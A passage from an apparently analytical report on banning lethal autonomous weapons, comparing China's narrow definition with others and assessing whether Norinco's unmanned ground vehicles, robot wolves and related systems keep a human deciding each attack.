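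A ban on development would still make that conversion riskier, because the army could not lawfully test the finished weapon or train soldiers to use it. Kania stresses that China's progress depends on testing, training and working out how to fight with new systems. Commanders would have good reason to distrust a weapon they had never tried. A full ban would therefore probably give other countries more warning, though it could not remove the danger.

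Both kinds of ban would be hard to police. Kania points out that nobody can judge a weapon's autonomy by its appearance, since the same machine may run under remote control or by itself. A ban on use would not require inspecting laboratories, but violations would still be hard to prove, because outsiders would see the damage from an attack but not whether an operator had approved the shot. The best evidence would be in the attacking army's own records.

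Another weakness of a protocol that banned only use is that a company could still sell the weapon to a country that had not joined. Kania wrote in 2020 that Chinese companies had made over 90 per cent of armed drone sales, so the omission matters in China's case. Negotiators could fix it without restricting development by copying the blinding laser protocol's ban on transfers.

Article 36 would also give a use-only ban some force in peacetime. If a treaty prohibited every use of a weapon, a party to Additional Protocol I that began to develop one would have to conclude that its army could never lawfully fire it. The government could still build the weapon and keep the review secret, but its lawyers could cite a clear rule against the project, which they can't do today.

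Kania argues that China's definition does not cover weapons that armies want, because no military appears interested in a weapon that its operators can never stop. China's version of the ban would be easy to adopt mainly because it would require so little of states. Extending it to development and production under the same definition would change very little, as states would only be promising not to build something they had no plans to build. The definition is therefore a bigger problem than the use-only limit that campaigners attack. A use-only ban on weapons that select and attack people without human approval would restrain more armies than a complete ban on weapons with all five of China's characteristics. Such a use-only ban could be a workable first step, particularly with a clause on transfers.

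### Do other states face the same charge?

Campaigners name China as one of several countries building these weapons. Human Rights Watch lists China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as heavy investors in autonomous weapons. PAX's April 2019 report covers the same six countries and France. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a summary describing each country's weapons programmes and UN position. Kayser's ten examples include two each from China, Israel, Russia and the United States.

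The charge of double standards applies only to a government that condemns what it does itself. The United States, Russia and Israel build autonomous weapons and openly oppose a treaty against them, so they are consistent, but they offer less restraint than China. Professor Jinghan Zeng told a UK Parliament committee that China's repeated calls for a ban set it apart from other major players. Critics who focus on hypocrisy can end up treating China, which offers a weak ban, more harshly than the states that offer none.

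China does, however, benefit from appearing on a list of states that want to ban killer robots, because most people who see the list will not read the footnote about China. It is fair to scrutinise China more closely for that reason, but the other countries on the list should get the same scrutiny. Pakistan, which in May 2013 became the first state to call for a ban, is listed without a footnote. According to PAX, Pakistan was reportedly considering buying the Blowfish in 2019. That would not contradict its position if an operator has to approve each attack, but China can make the same defence.

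China is not the only state to define LAWS narrowly. PAX reports that in March 2019 Russia defined them as unmanned systems that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator", which would also exclude a weapon with a human on the loop. The US Defense Department uses a much wider definition in its internal rules. According to Kania, it covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

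The United States rejects a binding treaty but has published rules for its own forces, which it can change at any time. China says it wants a binding treaty, but Kania knew of no comparable Chinese rules in 2020, and Zeng told the British committee that he had no information about any Chinese law or regulation specifically on autonomous weapons. China could publish such rules without agreement in Geneva, and they would be better evidence of its intentions than another statement in favour of a ban.

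## Whether Norinco's machines would fall under a ban

None of Norinco's known armed ground vehicles would fall under the ban that China has proposed. Most would probably also fall outside the wider ban that campaigners want, because public evidence suggests that software drives the vehicles while a person fires the weapons. A software update could bring them under the wider ban.

### Vehicles that drive themselves

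Sales material often calls an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) "autonomous" whether it can steer itself to a point on a map or find and attack a target without human approval. Slijper objects to software that selects and attacks targets, but does not regard military navigation software as a problem in itself. Nearly all the firm evidence about Norinco's UGVs concerns their ability to drive themselves.

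The Sharp Claw 1 is a 70 cm long tracked robot that carries a 7.62 mm machine gun into buildings, caves and tunnels. When Norinco exhibited it at the 2014 airshow in Zhuhai, in southern China, the trade website Army Recognition (2014) listed "autonomous safe driving" among the robot's abilities, but said that an operator wearing a light control unit fired the gun remotely.

The Chinese army's Eastern Theatre Command confirmed on social media that the Sharp Claw I is in service with the army but did not say how many it had, according to Janes' *Norinco's Sharp Claw I UGV in service with Chinese army*. StrategyPage's *Armor* (December 2020) reported that the machine gun is active when the vehicle operates autonomously. However, its next sentence describes this as an ability to return fire "when scouting under remote control", which is the usual arrangement. The report is therefore not good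 evidence that a Sharp Claw chooses its own targets.

The Sharp Claw 2 is a one-tonne, six-wheeled vehicle with the same calibre of gun. Army Recognition's *Sharp Claw 2 UGV 6x6 Unmanned Ground Vehicle* says it performs tasks "independently or together with soldiers", but also lists one operator. "Independently" may mean only that it can work without infantry alongside it.

The newest Sharp Claw, the 2.1-tonne VU-T2, comes closer to automatic targeting. Norinco showed it with a 12.7 mm machine gun and a missile launcher at UMEX, an exhibition of unmanned systems, in January 2026. According to Army Recognition's *China Advances Sharp Claw VU-T2 Tracked UGV Toward Future Ground Combat* (2026), its cameras, radar and laser scanner support autonomous or semi-autonomous navigation and let it detect and identify fixed or moving targets ahead. A crew of two controls it from up to 1.5 km away with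 a portable terminal, or about 3 km with a larger station.

The VU-T2's software identifies targets, which is different from deciding to attack them, and nothing in the description suggests that the VU-T2 fires by itself. But its crew may come to rely on the software when choosing what to shoot at.

The VU-T10 is much heavier, at about 12 tonnes, and carries a 30 mm cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun and an anti-tank missile launcher, according to Mandal's *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*. Its remote control station is in a separate command vehicle. Norinco posted footage of it firing the cannon on 20 July but gave no results. Army Recognition's *China Tests VU-T10 UGV Tank to Redefine the Future* (2025) dates the footage to 2025. That fits a report in *PLA Watch* (Morris and Gao, 2025) of a large Norinco firing demonstration in Inner Mongolia on 21 July that year, which may be the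 same event.

Army Recognition's article describes the VU-T10 as a vehicle that people operate remotely, although its headline uses the phrase "autonomous fire support". The vehicle appeared at an Abu Dhabi arms fair in 2023, before the 2024 Zhuhai show that the article gives as its first appearance. Shephard Media's *IDEX 2023* (2023) described an 11-tonne version at the Abu Dhabi fair with a remote-controlled turret. None of these accounts describes the VU-T10 as choosing what to fire at.

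### Whose robot wolves?

The armed four-legged robots known as wolves are harder to attribute. China South Industries Group, a separate state-owned arms company, designed the ones shown at Zhuhai in November 2024. Morris and Gao also credit it with the 70 kg wolves that joined infantry in a televised army exercise in July 2025. But Norinco footage from the same month included a "Machine Wolf", which Mandal treats as a Norinco product.

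A change of ownership probably explains some of the confusion. *长安东风重组生变* (Xiong and Gong, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the Chinese government approved a plan to split off China South Industries' car business and put the rest into Norinco Group. By December 2026 Norinco Group was presenting the wolves as its own. *中国机器狼又进化了！“狼窝”内部画面公开* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ben Chi, a Norinco Group expert, told state radio that the latest wolves were an upgrade of those at the 2024 show.

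It is therefore reasonable to attribute the 2026 wolves to Norinco, but not to treat the 2024 wolves as evidence of what Norinco was building then. It remains unclear whether the Machine Wolf in the 2025 footage was a separate Norinco design or a China South Industries one.

The new version travels in a "wolf den", a wheeled carrier that can drive itself into a dangerous area and release several wolves. The wolves then cross ground that wheeled vehicles cannot, such as steps or rubble. They can carry rifles, rockets or small missiles, and a network links them so they can search an area and attack together. Zheng (2026) reports in *聚焦航展丨机器狼升级！可以通过“狼窝”定向投送执行任务* that people in the rear command the whole group.

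Command from the rear could mean that a commander approves every shot, or that a commander orders the pack to clear a street and leaves the shooting to it. Only the first would clearly keep a human in the loop.

Norinco Group also brought a robot "spider" and a robot "tiger" to the December show. State television promoted their heavy firepower (Guan, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *“狼”扛枪、“虎”扛炮！机器人家族整体亮相珠海航展*) but did not explain how soldiers control them.

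### The P60 and its DeepSeek model

The P60 is a weak example of an autonomous weapon, though it may drive more autonomously than any of the other vehicles. Reuters attributed this 50 km/h support vehicle to Norinco, but Asia Times (2025) traced the name to Landship, a Chinese self-driving company. Landship said it had combined its own civilian driving software with DeepSeek's language models, which it used to process information and make decisions.

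This suggests that Landship's software steers the vehicle and the DeepSeek model does something else, though Landship's account is too vague to confirm it. Online footage from the February 2025 arms fair in Abu Dhabi shows the vehicle on Norinco's stand under another name, CS/VP16B. The two accounts can both be right if Norinco supplied or marketed a vehicle that ran Landship's software.

It is less certain that the exhibited vehicle was running DeepSeek. The fair closed on 21 February, and Landship announced the installation on 27 February. It may have installed the model before the fair or only afterwards.

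Neither report says that the P60 carries a weapon, recognises targets or has any part in a decision to fire. Landship claimed that DeepSeek could pick out military targets in satellite images, but it was describing possible uses of the model, not this vehicle. On this evidence, the P60 would not fall under any of the proposed bans.

### What Norinco has said about human control

Norinco does not appear to have published a policy on human control. It had none on record when PAX surveyed the industry in 2019, and it did not answer Reuters' questions about military AI in 2025. A spokesperson quoted that year in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said Norinco was putting more resources into unmanned systems and "intelligent, network-centric distributed combat", but did not say who would decide to fire.

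Such a policy could be short. Milrem, an Estonian company that makes a comparable UGV, told PAX that its work on autonomy was "only for the mobility" of the vehicle. If the same is true of the Sharp Claw, Norinco could say so.

Reuters notes that China's defence leaders have publicly committed themselves to keeping weapons under human control. A July 2025 commentary in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, proposed rules for humanoid robots, which Morris and Gao summarise. Under these rules, the robots would have to obey people, tell civilians from combatants and use proportionate force, but a person would have to verify an attack only in some situations. The commentary's development plan ended in full autonomy in combat. The commentary concerns future robots and does not bind Norinco.

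### One vehicle, four definitions

The VU-T10 is a good test case because published descriptions of its controls are fairly clear. Norinco has shown an operator controlling it remotely from the command vehicle. For this comparison, we assume that the operator also chooses each target.

Now suppose Norinco built a different version. An officer marks out a square kilometre on a map and switches the vehicle on. Its software, which uses AI to recognise armoured vehicles, searches that area, picks a target and fires. The operator watches a video feed and can stop the attack. There is no evidence that Norinco has built this version. The last column of the table covers the same version without the stop command.

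| Definition | VU-T10 as shown | Hypothetical version with a stop command | Hypothetical version without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's five characteristics, all required | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| US directive 3000.09 | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| Campaigners' meaningful human control | Outside | Probably covered | Covered |
| Chinese military's 2011 "AI weapon" | Outside | Covered | Covered |

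The vehicle as shown meets only the first of China's five characteristics, lethality. The hypothetical version with a stop command also meets only that one. Its operator supervises it, so human control is not absent throughout the task, and the operator can end the attack. It looks for armoured vehicles, so it does not kill regardless of the target. It also does not learn new functions in the field. China's test therefore classes both versions the same way, even though a soldier fires the cannon on the first and the second fires its own.

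Removing the stop command would not change that result. The vehicle would then meet the characteristic of impossible termination, and probably the one on autonomy, but not the two on indiscriminate killing and learning. States could ban it under China's proposal only if they treated the five characteristics as examples, which one phrase in China's 2022 paper might allow.

The stop command matters more for China's "acceptable" category, which requires one. The vehicle could qualify if it had a working stop command and complied with the law of war. If it lacked the command, it would be neither banned nor acceptable. Adding one is a simple way to make such a weapon easier to defend in Geneva.

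The remote-controlled VU-T10 falls outside directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rules, because a person selects the target. It would still fall outside if it fired a missile that homed in on a target the operator had chosen. The directive's definition covers the hypothetical version, with or without a stop command, because it applies to any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

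The directive is not a ban, however, so an American company could build the hypothetical VU-T10 for the US military if the project satisfied the Pentagon's rules.

The campaigners' test, meaningful human control, is harder to apply because it concerns the quality of control. Even a remote-controlled weapon could fail it if the operator had poor information and accepted whatever target the software suggested. Norinco's descriptions give no reason to assume the VU-T10 is used this way, but they do not rule it out.

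Whether a ban would cover the hypothetical version depends on what the operator can do in practice. If the software marks a target and fires two seconds later, while the operator is watching four other vehicles, the operator has a stop button but hardly any chance to use it. The operator has much more control if the software waits thirty seconds, the area is empty desert and there is only one vehicle to watch. Some states might accept that arrangement. Campaigners who want a person to decide on each attack would still reject it, because the vehicle fires if the operator does nothing.

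A stop command also has to reach the vehicle. The VU-T2 can travel more than 100 km, but its crew can control it from only about 3 km away, and an enemy may jam the signal at any distance. An autonomous version might be programmed either to cease fire or to carry on when it lost contact. If it carried on, its operator could no longer stop it, even if the brochure described it as supervised by a human. It is unclear whether China's criterion of impossible termination covers a weapon that can be stopped except when its signal is jammed.

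The Chinese military's 2011 dictionary definition of an "AI weapon" covers both hypothetical versions, because AI finds, distinguishes and destroys the target automatically. It excludes the VU-T10 as shown, where the operator does these things. The results for these examples are the same under the American directive, but the two definitions can differ. A simple gun that fired at any source of heat would count as autonomous under the directive, but it would not be an AI weapon because it would not use AI.

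A Chinese officer could therefore call the hypothetical VU-T10 an AI weapon and a Chinese diplomat could say it was not a lethal autonomous weapons system, and both would be correct. Kania adds that some Chinese military researchers discuss "levels of intelligence" in weapons, which would allow for intermediate cases.

An unmanned tracked launcher may already be closer to the hypothetical VU-T10 than any Norinco vehicle with a gun. It carries dozens of small loitering munitions and appeared in footage of export models that the Zhuhai organisers released in December 2026. The munitions can circle for some time within a range of more than ten kilometres, then search for and attack targets autonomously, according to Legal Daily's *采用新能源动力、可联网智能作战，细看航展“无人军团”* (2026). If that description is accurate and no operator approves the attack, the American definition would cover the munitions, and the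 campaigners' probably would too. China's would cover them only if they also killed indiscriminately, learned in the field and could not be stopped.

The article does not name the launcher's maker, so it is not evidence against Norinco. But Norinco makes similar equipment. Morris and Gao list loitering munitions and a vehicle-mounted launcher for drone swarms among the weapons in its July 2025 demonstration. Because a remote-controlled vehicle can release an autonomous weapon, anyone checking Norinco's vehicles against a treaty would have to examine the munitions they launch as well as the guns they carry.

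### What outsiders cannot see

A visitor to Norinco's stand can see the cannon and the cameras on a VU-T10, but cannot tell whether the cannon has an automatic mode or whether the factory has disabled it. The version on the stand may also differ from the one the Chinese army buys.

Videos have a similar limitation. The July 2025 footage shows that the VU-T10 can fire its cannon, but not who chose the target, how long that person had to decide, or how often the gun missed. It also doesn't show how the vehicle behaves when it loses its radio link, which matters a great deal for any weapon whose makers promise that a person can stop it.

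Patents and purchasing notices reveal more about intentions. Reuters found two dozen that described efforts to make drones recognise and track targets, or fly together with little human help. It could not establish whether all the products existed, and warned that a patent does not prove the technology works. The documents concerned drones, so they are only indirect evidence about ground vehicles.

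Companies have reasons to exaggerate, since a buyer may pay more for "intelligent" equipment, and armies have reasons to conceal what they can do. Kania warns that China's disclosures may include deliberate misdirection. The public evidence therefore cannot rule out that Norinco has built a ground vehicle that chooses and attacks its own targets, although the company has not shown one publicly.
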